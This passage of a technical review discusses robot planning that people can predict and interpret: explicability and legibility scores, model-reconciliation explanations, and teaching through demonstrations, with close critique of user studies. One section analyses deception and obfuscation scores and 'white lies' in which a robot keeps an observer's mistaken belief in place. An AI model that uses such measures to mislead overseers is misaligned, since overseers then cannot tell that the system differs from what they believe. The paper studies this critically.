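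The Bayesian version also differs from the distance measure by taking into account how many better routes the robot had. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that a detour should be more surprising if there were many, even when the gap between the detour and the best route is the same. In their account, the better routes take up probability that the detour would otherwise have had.

Whether this follows depends on how one sets up M0. Suppose an office has only two routes, a direct one and a detour that costs 2 units more, beta is 1, and the prior for M0 is 0.01. The detour's explicability is then about 0.96. If three more routes open, each costing 1 unit more than the direct one, and the detour's likelihood under M0 stays the same, its explicability drops to about 0.92, as they predict. But in their appendix they calculate that likelihood as 1 divided by the number of feasible routes, so the extra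 routes also make the detour less likely under M0, and its explicability rises slightly, to about 0.97. They add the condition that new routes must not reduce the probability of the best ones, but the standard noisy-rationality formula doesn't meet it.

### Deception, obfuscation and white lies

A robot that can calculate what an observer will believe can also use the calculation to mislead her. Sreedharan and colleagues define a deception score as −P(true model | prefix), so that a behaviour is more deceptive the less probable it makes the truth. For obfuscation, where the aim is to leave the observer unsure, they use the entropy of her beliefs. Entropy is zero when she is certain of one hypothesis, and it is 1 bit when she is evenly torn between two. These are the values for the three paths worked through above:

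| Path | Explicability | Legibility | Deception score | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start that suits both errands | 0.99 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.06 |
| Start that suits only coffee | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.08 |
| Detour | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.48 |

Entropy gives a sensible ranking here, with the start that suits both errands as the best way to keep the manager guessing. The deception score is less sensible because it ranks the detour as the most deceptive of the three, although the detour only baffles the manager and doesn't persuade her of anything false about the errand. Explicability minus legibility would be closer to the ordinary meaning of deception, because it is the probability she gives to explicit models with the wrong goal. It is about 0.50 for the start that suits both errands and 0 for the other two.

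The problem is harder when the observer doesn't consider the robot's true model possible. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, explicable planning is meant for this situation, because if the observer did consider the true model, the robot could simply do what is best for it and she would understand. For example, the manager may believe that a robot can do something it can't. To be explicable, the robot has to act like one of the robots she imagines. She then gives its true model a probability of zero, so the deception score is at its maximum.

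They suggest that one could regard such behaviour as a white lie, since its only purpose is to make the interaction easier. They also describe a milder version, in which the robot picks whichever of its optimal plans best fits the observer's expectations. They call this a lie by omission, because the robot acts as it otherwise would but leaves her mistaken belief in place.

This hardly matters to a passer-by in the corridor, but it matters more to the floor manager, who has to notice when the robot isn't what she thinks it is. When the true model is missing from her list, M0 is her only correct hypothesis, and a robot that maximises explicability acts to make her abandon it. So a designer can't tell from a high explicability score alone whether people understand a robot or are wrong about it and don't suspect it.

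### Three user studies

The preprint includes three studies with participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each, Sreedharan and colleagues used a filter question to exclude people who had misread the set-up.

One study tested whether better alternatives make a detour more surprising. Each participant saw two nearly identical maps side by side, one of which left more routes open to the robot, and rated the robot's plan on each map from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). Of 34 usable responses, Sreedharan and colleagues kept the 22 from people who had said they expected a straight path. Average surprise was 8.227 on the map with more routes and 7.591 on the other, a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.0401).

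The difference is 0.64 points, and the p-value is only slightly below the usual threshold of 0.05. With a third of the responses filtered out, a few more or fewer participants could have pushed it above that threshold. Participants also saw both maps together, so the extra routes stood out. Someone who sees only one office might not consider the routes the robot didn't take.

Another study tested whether a plan that fits two errands is as explicable as a plan that fits only one, using the two maps from the appendix. Each participant saw one map. They learned that the robot was after coffee, mail or something they didn't know about, and rated their surprise on a seven-point scale. After filtering, the average was 2.218 for the 32 people whose map suited both errands and 1.867 for the 31 whose map suited only coffee (p = 0.4). (An average of 1.867 is impossible for 31 whole-number ratings,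 though it fits 30, so there may be a small error in the count.)

Sreedharan and colleagues say that this result conforms to their hypothesis, but a high p-value means only that the study failed to find a difference, not that none exists. To support equality, they would have had to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Both averages are also close to the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. People may well be somewhat less surprised when only one errand fits, and a study of this size could easily miss that difference.

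In the remaining study, which gave the clearest result, each participant saw the start of one path and guessed the robot's goal. Participants were told that the goal might be coffee or mail but that the robot might have other tasks, and the maps also showed a plant and a trash bin that weren't in the instructions. One group saw a path that went so far to the right that the robot could no longer reach the mail. Of the 30 people left in this group after filtering, 27 said that the robot's goal was neither coffee nor mail, although the path would be strong evidence for coffee if those were the only possibilities. The other group saw a sensible path to the coffee, and 28 of 31 identified the goal.

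The result of 27 out of 30 is strong evidence that, in a cluttered room, people who know a robot may have other tasks don't treat ruling out one named goal as proof of the other. A designer who assumes they do will build a robot that confuses them. This agrees with the earlier dot-watching experiment, in which people became more willing to answer "neither" as the allowed detour grew.

It is less certain that the study supports M0 in particular. M0 stands for a purpose that the observer hasn't thought of, but these participants could see two other objects, a plant and a bin. The researchers had placed one in the direction of each possible path to balance the layout, so a person who saw the robot heading away from the coffee and towards an object could have concluded that it wanted the object. An ordinary inverse-planning model with the plant and the bin added as goals might have given the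 same answers without M0. The two groups also saw different paths but received the same warning about other tasks, so the study didn't test whether the warning affected their answers. A better test would show everyone the same detour in a room without the plant or the bin, and tell only half of them that the robot may have unknown tasks. If M0 is the right account, the people without the warning should mostly answer coffee.

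In the published version, Sreedharan and colleagues call these studies preliminary and say that validating the framework in more general settings will require further work.

### Later experiments

Later experiments involve the same measures but don't settle the question. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 100 people to judge robots in five settings, with 20 people in each. The participants read a description of the robot's plan and a definition, then said whether the plan was explicable, legible, predictable or obfuscatory. Average accuracy was at least 69%, except on the questions about legibility and predictability in a package-delivery setting. So people can mostly apply these definitions when given them. The study doesn't show that people reason this way unprompted, and it didn't test M0. In the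 legibility question about a robot carrying a block, for instance, the text told participants that it had to go to one of two places.

Verma and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 in place of the human observer. A robot could in principle ask a language model how a plan would look to a person before carrying it out. On the plain descriptions, GPT-4's answers were close to people's. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the human observer couldn't see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer, and GPT-4 got only one of the 20 cases right. When they showed 20 people a blurred video of a real robot, 75% correctly chose "can't say". They used GPT-4 as it was in September 2023, so current models may not fail in the same way. Anyone who wants to replace human observers with a model can still easily check whether its answers change when the observer can't see anything.

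*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reports an experiment that varied a robot's explainability, legibility and predictability separately. Predictability significantly affected several outcomes (p < 0.001), and its reported interactions with the other two factors were not significant. The experiment did not vary the observer's own doubt about whether she knows what the robot might be doing, so the evidence for the central claim about M0 still comes mainly from the 27 people who answered "neither".

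### Meeting the same robot again

The framework covers a single encounter. Sreedharan and colleagues say that, for legibility and predictability, the observer's posterior can serve as her prior in the next encounter. Explicability is less simple. In the earlier example, the posterior for coffee is 0.10 after one detour. If the robot makes the same detour the next day and the observer updates again, that posterior falls to about 0.0003, and almost all the remaining probability goes to M0. By this calculation, the robot's behavior becomes less explicable to her each time it repeats the detour.

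In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that an observer is most surprised by a robot's unexpected behaviour the first time and may eventually stop noticing it. The Bayesian observer can't get used to it because M0 never changes. M0 gives the hundredth detour the same small probability as the first, whereas a person would by then have formed a new idea, perhaps that the robot avoids a certain corridor, and would expect the detour. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a model of repeated encounters may need some way to work out what this new idea is. M0 can represent the moment a person realises she is wrong, but not what she comes to believe afterwards.

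The book handles repetition by discounting. Each time the robot repeats a task, there is some chance that the observer no longer minds, so later repetitions count for less. If a factor γ is the weight of each repetition relative to the one before, the total inexplicability over T repetitions is

(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ) × the inexplicability of one

With γ = 0.8, ten odd trips count as only about 4.5. But γ does not discount the robot's effort to avoid surprising people. If the robot takes a longer route to match their expectations, the extra distance counts in full on all ten trips.

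This is a reason to consider changing the room. In one example from the book, a robot waiter can't pass between two tables and has to go around them, but the customers don't know this and expect it to go straight through. Two barriers would lead them to expect the longer route. The restaurant pays for the barriers once, and the robot can then take its best available path without surprising anyone. Such changes need limits, because locking a robot in a cage would make it explicable but stop it from doing its job.

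A robot that works with the same person repeatedly can also earn some tolerance for unexpected behavior. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes a robot that tracks how much a person trusts it. The robot behaves as expected early on, and once it has built up trust, it takes more efficient routes that may look odd. In the paper's experiments, this could be much more efficient than always behaving as expected. The paper leaves for later work the question of whether people care if a plan was what they expected from the start or made sense only after an explanation.

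## A robot that explains a plan by correcting a person's model of it

The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think the tuck is a wasted step. The robot can't safely skip the step to match their expectations, but it can tell them that driving requires a tucked arm.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanations of this kind as corrections to the person's model. The robot's plan is the cheapest one in its own model, but the person's model seems to allow something better. If C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in that model, an explanation is needed when

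C(π, robot's model) = C*(robot's model), but C(π, person's model) > C*(person's model)

Each correction changes one thing in the person's model: a fact about the starting situation, a goal, the cost of an action, or what an action requires or does. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule, the robot could give explanations it knows to be false.

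### How much to correct

An explanation is complete if the plan is optimal in the person's corrected model. Listing every difference between the two models always achieves this, but the list may be very long. Listing only the differences that concern actions in the plan is quick, but it can leave the person believing that some other action would have been better. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest complete one. For the Fetch, it is the single correction that driving requires a tucked arm.

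That explanation can fail if the person later learns that driving also requires a crouch but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the robot's torso, because the plan then seems to lack a step. A monotonic explanation stays complete whichever of the remaining differences between the person's model and the robot's the person discovers later. The shortest such explanation for the Fetch consists of two corrections, that driving requires a crouch and that tucking the arm produces one. It doesn't include the original correction.

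### Searching through possible corrections

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017, a preprint of work published in 2019) describes a robot in a damaged building whose commander is outside with an old map. The commander expects the robot to take a corridor that is now blocked. Collapsed walls have opened a new passage, which is the robot's best route. The robot could also clear some rubble and take a third route.

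Suppose the corridor costs 4, the new passage 5 and the rubble route 8 (these costs are invented), and the commander already knows about the rubble. The robot's map differs from hers in four places: it shows a blocked corridor, two open walls along the new passage, and a blocked storeroom that is on none of the routes.

The search starts with the commander's map and finds the best route on it. If the robot's route is at least as good on that map, the search stops. Otherwise, it makes new copies of the map, each with one more correction, and repeats the check on each copy. It tries all single corrections before any pairs, and all pairs before any sets of three, so the first set that passes the check is a complete explanation with as few corrections as possible.

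| Corrections made | Cheapest route on the commander's map | Is the robot's route explained? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor, 4 | No |
| Corridor blocked | Rubble route, 8 | No |
| Corridor blocked, one wall open | Rubble route, 8 | No |
| Both walls open | Corridor, 4 | No |
| Corridor blocked, both walls open | New passage, 5 | Yes |

With both walls open, the commander can see that the robot's route is possible but still thinks the corridor is better. A complete explanation must also rule out the alternatives that look better. It can leave out the storeroom, which affects none of them.

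The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs the other way, starting from the robot's model. It looks for the largest set of differences that could stay uncorrected, in any combination, without making the plan suboptimal. The explanation corrects the remaining differences.

With n differences between the robot's model and the person's, there are 2^n possible models, and checking each one means solving a planning problem. In a block-stacking test by Chakraborti and colleagues, going from 3 differences to 10 raised the search time from 18 seconds to nearly two hours. How much shorter a minimal explanation is than the full list of differences depends on the task. Planetary rover problems needed only one or two corrections out of ten, but delivery problems needed four or five out of five. A faster approximate search returned three corrections for two delivery problems whose shortest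 complete explanation had five, so those explanations must have been incomplete.

### Explaining the plan or choosing an expected one

The robot can also avoid some of the explaining by choosing a costlier plan that the person expects. In the balancing paper, Chakraborti and colleagues have the robot minimise

number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan

where α sets how much the robot minds extra cost. Whatever it chooses must be optimal in the person's model once the person has heard the corrections. In the damaged building, the new passage needs three corrections and has no extra cost, while the rubble route needs one correction and costs 3 more. The robot should therefore clear the rubble if 1 + 3α is less than 3, which means that α is below two thirds. It can't avoid explaining altogether, because the route the commander expects is blocked.

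The averages from their user study allow a fuller comparison. The robot's best plans needed 2.5 corrections and cost 5.5, compromise plans needed 1 correction and cost 8.5, and fully expected plans needed none and cost 16. If we treat these as three options for one task, the penalties are:

| Plan | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
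| Expected plan | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The expected plan wins when α is below about 0.13, the compromise wins between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's best plan wins above 0.5. The averages come from different sets of maps, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

The formula measures the burden on the robot but not on the person. It counts every correction as 1, however hard it is to understand, and leaves out the person's effort in checking the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest learning α from each person's behaviour.

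### An explanation as evidence

In the original theory, the person has one model and accepts every correction. In the Bayesian version, she has several hypotheses, including the unknown-model hypothesis M0, and the robot's explanation is further evidence about which is right. A natural measure of an explanation's quality is then the rise in explicability that it causes:

P(M0 | behaviour) − P(M0 | behaviour, explanation)

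In the closing discussion of their 2020 preprint, Sreedharan and colleagues propose that information about the robot's model could raise explicability and legibility, and that information about its plan could raise predictability. They also suggest other kinds of explanation, such as a simplified model. The user studies for the 2020 and 2021 papers asked people to judge a robot's path without giving them explanations, so they didn't test these proposals.

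The calculation shows what such a test should look for. Suppose the commander gives M0 a prior of 0.01, a map with the new passage 0.0001, and her old map the rest. The robot's first moves have a likelihood of 0.0001 under the old map, 0.5 under the new one and 0.04 under M0, which makes explicability about 0.27. The robot then reports the changes. It would make this report with probability 0.9 if the new map is right and 0.001 if the old map is right. Explicability after the report depends on how likely she thinks a robot she doesn't understand would be to say the same thing.

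| Commander's view | Explicability before | Explicability after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 gives the report a probability of 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| M0 gives the report a probability of 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| As in the first row, but the new map has a prior of 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the second row, she thinks that a faulty robot might well report passages that aren't there, so the same explanation shifts her belief much less. In the third, she has never considered the new map, so it has zero probability for her. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so the explanation has to add the map to her hypotheses before it can shift her belief towards it. The original theory avoids this problem by replacing the person's model outright.

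A false explanation would also raise explicability as much as a true one if the person believed it, so a designer who uses this measure still needs the rule that corrections must agree with the robot's model.

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) develops a related measure in detail. Explanatory gain is the base-2 logarithm of P(claim | explanation) / P(claim), where the claim is what needs explaining. In one example, a person gives the claim a probability of 0.5. One explanation raises it to 0.55, a gain of 0.14, and another raises it to 1, a gain of 1. But the person gives the second explanation only a 9% chance of being true, because it conflicts with another of their beliefs. If they drop that belief, the chance rises to 50%. The robot therefore has to say which belief is wrong as well as what is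 right. Vasileiou and colleagues tested their algorithms on computational benchmarks, not on people.

### What people did with the corrections

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, which has the same main title as the 2017 paper, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the original theory on students in a simulated rescue. In the first experiment, participants played the robot. They saw the true map, a plan and a teammate's faulty map, and marked corrections on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Each was asked to explain 12 plans.

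The 12 people who weren't told to be brief mostly listed every difference. The 10 people told to use as little information as possible gave mostly minimally complete explanations. So people can produce such explanations but don't seem to by default, at least when the full list is short and there is no time limit. Participants agreed more readily that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

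Some researchers left corrections out of the robot's explanation if a teammate could infer them by watching the plan succeed. If the robot drives through a corridor marked as blocked, for example, the teammate can work out that the corridor is clear. An explanation given afterwards can therefore be shorter than one given in advance.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they asked for. Those who asked for explanations were mostly right, and the majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

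This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every plan that came with a complete explanation was optimal, so a participant who answered "optimal" whenever the robot explained itself would also have done well. On a few maps the explanation showed only that the plan would work, and participants generally drew the right conclusion there too, which is more convincing. But the experiment had no comparison group that judged the same plans without being able to ask for an explanation, so we can't tell how much the corrections improved people's judgements.

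People asked for explanations less often when the plan was already optimal on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to cautious play and the difficulty of finding the best route unaided. Their analysis covers 447 cases, although 27 people with 12 maps each would produce only 324, and they don't explain the difference. The balancing paper reports the same experiment, so it doesn't add independent support.

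A plan may have several shortest explanations, and the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people don't value them equally. People may also change more of their model than the robot asks them to. In *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), Vasileiou and Yeoh argue that people who meet a contradiction look for an explanation of it, and often revise more beliefs than consistency requires. They report support from two studies with people. A commander who hears that one corridor is blocked might conclude that the whole wing is unsafe, and then the robot's prediction of her corrected model would be wrong.

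### When the robot doesn't know the person's model

To find the right corrections, the robot has to know what the person believes. The 2017 paper assumes that the robot knows this, that both models are in the same formal language, and that the person can plan as well as the robot. The last assumption looks doubtful, because participants often wanted help with plans that were optimal on their own maps. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows the person's model, because describing everything one believes to a robot is a lot of work.

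A robot that is unsure of a person's model can plan for several possible models and give an explanation that works for all of them. In the damaged building, a robot that doesn't know whether the commander has heard about the blocked corridor would mention it. This is safe, but the explanation gets longer as the robot's uncertainty grows. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) instead trains a stand-in for the person's model in advance, using simple feedback on actions, and uses it to predict the effect of an explanation. Vasileiou and colleagues let the robot assign probabilities to what the person might believe, but it must still start with those probabilities.

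Other researchers avoid modelling the person in full. The assistive system uses a language model to compare the user's question with the robot's information and guess where the two differ. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a person's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) goes further by reconciling records of where a task stands without modelling the recipient's beliefs. That suits a handover, where the next worker mainly needs the facts, but it won't identify the false belief that makes a plan look wrong.

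### What a "why" question reveals

If the commander asks, "Why did you go that way?", she probably has an alternative in mind. If she means the corridor, the robot only needs to tell her that it is blocked. If she means the rubble route, the robot should tell her about the two open walls. Either answer is shorter than the complete explanation, which has to show that the robot's route is better than every alternative.

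Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people work out which alternative a "why" question leaves unspoken. Four groups, 200 participants in total, read the same 15 short stories. In one story, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and someone asks why. One group chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. Of the other groups, one said what could happen next (before learning what Sally did), one said which alternative was closest to what happened, and one said what could have happened instead.

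| Judgement | Correlation with the alternative chosen |
|---|---|
| What could happen next | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 |

The best guide was therefore hindsight expectation, what people thought could have happened once they knew the outcome. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning works better than the window. Beforehand, Frank might seem as likely to act as Sally. Once readers know that Sally acted, the obvious alternative is for her to have turned on the air conditioning.

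A robot that used only the commander's original expectations could therefore answer the wrong question. It should first update its estimate of her beliefs to account for what she has just seen, then work out which other action she would now consider likely. It can also learn about her model from her question, because she presumably thinks the alternative was possible.

The three judgements overlap a good deal (expectations before and after the event correlated at 0.86), so the study doesn't separate them cleanly. Participants also guessed what an imaginary questioner meant, so the results show how people interpret a question, not how often they are right. And they chose from three written options, without the tone of voice that often makes a question's meaning clear in conversation.

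Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories and GPT-5.2's in 10, but those of two much smaller models matched in only 6 and 5. Newer models may do better. For now, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots "why" questions may need to state the alternative they have in mind. A robot that is unsure which alternative a person means could also ask. In the commander's case, that would take one short question about the corridor.

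## A driving agent that shows examples of its behaviour

Explaining one plan doesn't tell a person what the agent will do in other situations. Suppose a self-driving car has to change lanes before a right turn, and brakes sharply to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety well ahead of speed will expect this, but one who doesn't may be frightened. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed teaching passengers what such a car is trying to achieve by showing them a few well-chosen examples of how it drives.

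The car's objective is a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to other cars, acceleration and distance from its goal. Huang and colleagues assume that the passenger knows the features but not the weights, written θ. (The passenger only needs a feel for the trade-offs, not the actual numbers.) The passenger starts with a prior over possible weights and updates it after watching n examples:

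P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × … × P(example n | θ)

This is inverse planning applied to several complete drives. The car always drives in the best way for its true weights, θ*, so the examples show its real behaviour. The designer chooses only the traffic situations, picking the set that gives the highest P(θ* | examples). The selection program adds one situation at a time and stops at ten, or when no further example would raise this probability.

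### What a passenger can tell apart

The likelihood P(example | θ) depends on how precisely the passenger can judge a drive. In the exact model, it is 1 if the path is the best possible for θ and 0 otherwise, so a single path that is even slightly worse than the best rules out θ permanently.

The approximate models use a distance d between the path shown and the best path for θ. In one model, the passenger keeps θ as a possibility if d is below a threshold. In another, the passenger gives the path a likelihood proportional to exp(−λ × d), where λ sets how much distance matters. If d is the reward lost, this is the noisy rationality model again, with λ in place of beta. Huang and colleagues also tried the physical distance between the two paths, and a cruder measure that treats all paths with the same strategy, such as merging in front, as identical.

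Suppose the car is aggressive, and the prior is 0.5 each for aggressive and defensive. When the car merges into an empty lane, the best paths for the two objectives are on average half a metre apart. When it merges into traffic, an aggressive car cuts in front and a defensive one drops behind, so the paths are 10 metres apart. The table gives the posterior for the aggressive objective, based on these invented distances.

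| Passenger | After five merges into an empty lane | After one merge into traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tolerance of 1 metre | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gradual, λ = 0.2 per metre | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The gradual passenger would need 20 merges into an empty lane to learn as much as from one merge into traffic. The exact passenger learns everything from the first merge into an empty lane, because a difference of half a metre is enough to rule out a defensive car. When Huang and colleagues selected examples for an exact learner, their program stopped after one, because every other set of weights they considered would have produced at least a slightly different path in that situation.

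### The driving study

Huang and colleagues generated 21,216 highway situations, each with the agent's car and one other car. In most, the two cars don't affect each other. In the rest, the agent has to make a choice, such as whether to merge in front of the other car or behind it, or whether to follow a slow car or pass it.

The researchers recruited 191 people online, of whom 161 passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples selected under one model of the learner, then saw six new situations with four possible paths in each. They picked the path that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was this rating if they were right and minus this rating if they were wrong.

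The best approximate model used physical distance with a fixed tolerance, and people taught with it scored higher than people taught with the exact model (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models after seeing the results, so the p-value overstates the evidence. A simple correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.13.

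They then compared the best-performing method with no teaching. Another 28 people watched eight randomly chosen situations, as if they had just ridden along. People who saw the selected examples did better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

People who had seen the car merge in front but never behind tended to think it always merged in front. On the test where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging. Huang and colleagues therefore added examples until every strategy appeared at least once. With this addition, examples chosen by their best model beat random examples (p = 0.049), while random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). They conclude that the model of the learner helps in addition to coverage. But they report no direct test between those two groups, and the difference between them could be small even though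 only one result is significant. The evidence for coverage is also shaky. They report an overall effect with F(1,107) = 1.82 and p = 0.07, but that F corresponds to a p of about 0.18.

A passenger who inferred weights should be less likely to make this mistake. Seeing the car cut in front would suggest that its objective gives weight to speed, but the passenger could still work out that it would brake if the gap were too small. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn the behaviour directly, without inferring an objective.

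### People who infer goals and people who copy actions

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. An agent's policy is its rule for what to do in each situation, and a summary of the policy is a small set of situations shown with the agent's actions. A person might use the summary to infer the agent's goal (inverse reinforcement learning), then plan as the agent would. They might instead copy actions, by finding the most similar situation in the summary and predicting the same action without considering a goal.

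A learner that infers the agent's goal benefits from a summary whose examples narrow down that goal, while a learner that copies the agent benefits from examples that resemble as many other situations as possible. Lage and colleagues simulated both kinds of learner on a grid where the agent's rewards depended on the colours of the tiles, and tested them on questions that were later given to people. The simulated learners were right 78% to 100% of the time with a summary made for their kind, but only 11% to 22% of the time with a summary made for the other kind.

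They then gave 147 people one of the two summaries, either for the grid or for a simulator of HIV treatment. In the simulator, the agent switched two drugs on or off according to six blood measures, whose names the researchers had disguised. Each person predicted nine actions and described how they had decided.

| | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Described copying | 78% | 15% |
| Described inferring a goal | One person | 27% |
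| Accuracy with the summary for copiers | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy with the summary for goal-inferrers | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the HIV task, where nearly everyone who described a clear method was copying, the summary for copiers worked significantly better. The choice of summary made no difference in the grid task. There, the 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. This doesn't prove that inferring goals helped, because more attentive people may be better at both finding the goal and predicting. Most people's descriptions of their method were also too vague to classify.

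Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy the examples they are shown when a task is unfamiliar. Most people can easily imagine walking towards a blue square, but few can plan a course of treatment from six unlabelled bars. If Lage and colleagues are right, a designer can't assume that people learn the same way from every agent, and should ask some users how they make their predictions before choosing what to show them.

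### Showing people what they don't expect

Even a learner who infers goals gains little from an example they could have predicted. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) therefore chose each demonstration by comparing it with what the learner would otherwise expect.

In the main example, a delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 3 for going through mud. It first makes a two-step detour around mud, so the learner can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. But it might be far larger, so the learner could reasonably expect the robot to make a four-step detour as well. The robot actually drives through the mud when the detour would take four steps, so showing this is a good second demonstration.

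Suppose the learner starts by thinking any penalty for mud from 0 to 10 steps is equally plausible. The first demonstration, a two-step detour, narrows the range to between 2 and 10. Another two-step detour would leave it unchanged, but driving through the mud to avoid a four-step detour would narrow it to between 2 and 4, a quarter of its previous width. Lee and colleagues select the demonstration that shrinks the range of plausible weights the most. They do this for several features at once, and compare the robot's path with paths that would make sense to someone with the learner's current beliefs. An earlier method compared it with paths that differed by one odd action, which people are unlikely to consider.

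They tested both methods on 216 people and excluded four as outliers. Overall, the methods did about equally well. On difficult tests, people who had seen the surprising demonstrations predicted the robot's best path 44% of the time, compared with 37% for the others (p = 0.048). On easy tests they did worse than the others, at 83% compared with 90%. This drop came from the group that saw demonstrations about all the features from the start, which scored only 75%. The group that learned about the features a few at a time scored 91%, but also reported the most mental effort.

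A demonstration can surprise someone so much that they learn nothing from it, and a fixed lesson can't detect this. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) adds tests during the lesson. Its program keeps a large sample of the learner's possible beliefs about the weights, and after each demonstration or test answer it raises the probability of the beliefs that fit. When the learner gets a test wrong, the program shows the right answer, picks a new demonstration for that misunderstanding and tests again.

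The study measured regret, the reward that the robot would lose by taking the path the person predicted. Across 204 people, average regret was 0.42 with a fixed lesson and 0.24 with the full programme, a reduction of 43%. Most of the improvement came from the harder of two tasks. A version with tests and corrections but no extra demonstrations had an average regret of 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either. No group received the extra demonstrations without the model of people's beliefs, so the improvement may come more from practice than from Bayesian inference. People's own ratings of how well they understood the robot didn't differ between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

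More recent work adds little evidence about what helps people. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also describes a method that tailors demonstrations to the user's beliefs. It reports good results in computational tests but leaves studies with people to future work. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed a method from mathematics teaching. Some participants saw a robot take a wrong path that earlier participants had often predicted, and had to explain and correct the error. Others predicted the path themselves and explained their reasoning, and a control group only made predictions.

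Narayan tested 39 people, 30 of whom returned for a second test about a day later, and found no significant differences between the groups. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, and the control group got slightly worse. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret), though Narayan presents them as a sign of better retention.

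The written explanations are more useful. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, and only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. The 15 also tended to predict better. Narayan takes this as support for modelling learners as people who infer the agent's goals. That is reasonable for small grids with a few kinds of coloured square, but most people in the HIV task copied demonstrations instead.

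### Observers who see a routine

An observer can also model an agent as following a routine, which falls between a goal and a list of remembered actions. When someone steps onto a crossing, a driver can predict that they will walk to the other side, even if the driver doesn't know where they are going or why. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that observers often treat other agents as following such routines, and that short computer programs represent these routines well.

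Their system, ROTE, asks a language model to write many Python programs that could have produced the behaviour seen so far. It then applies Bayes' rule to the programs:

P(program | behaviour) ∝ P(program) × product over steps of P(action | situation, program)

Shorter programs are meant to have a higher prior. At each step, the action that a program predicts has probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally, which allows for some noise. With five available actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. One wrong prediction therefore lowers a program's probability by a factor of 36 relative to a program that predicted the step correctly.

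In one example, a household robot picks up a toy. At that point it might be tidying toys in the bedroom or putting them on chairs in the living room. Once it places the toy on a chair, ROTE assigns nearly all the probability to programs that put toys on chairs in the living room, and can predict the next trip without inferring the robot's goals.

A routine generalises to new places better than a remembered action, because "take each toy to a chair" works in any house with toys and chairs. But if someone removes the chairs, an observer can't use the routine to predict where the toys will go, though one who knew the goal could guess. Learning a routine instead of the goal might also explain the driving mistakes. A passenger who had only seen the car merge in front could have learned "merge in front", and would need to see it merge behind to learn that the routine has a condition.

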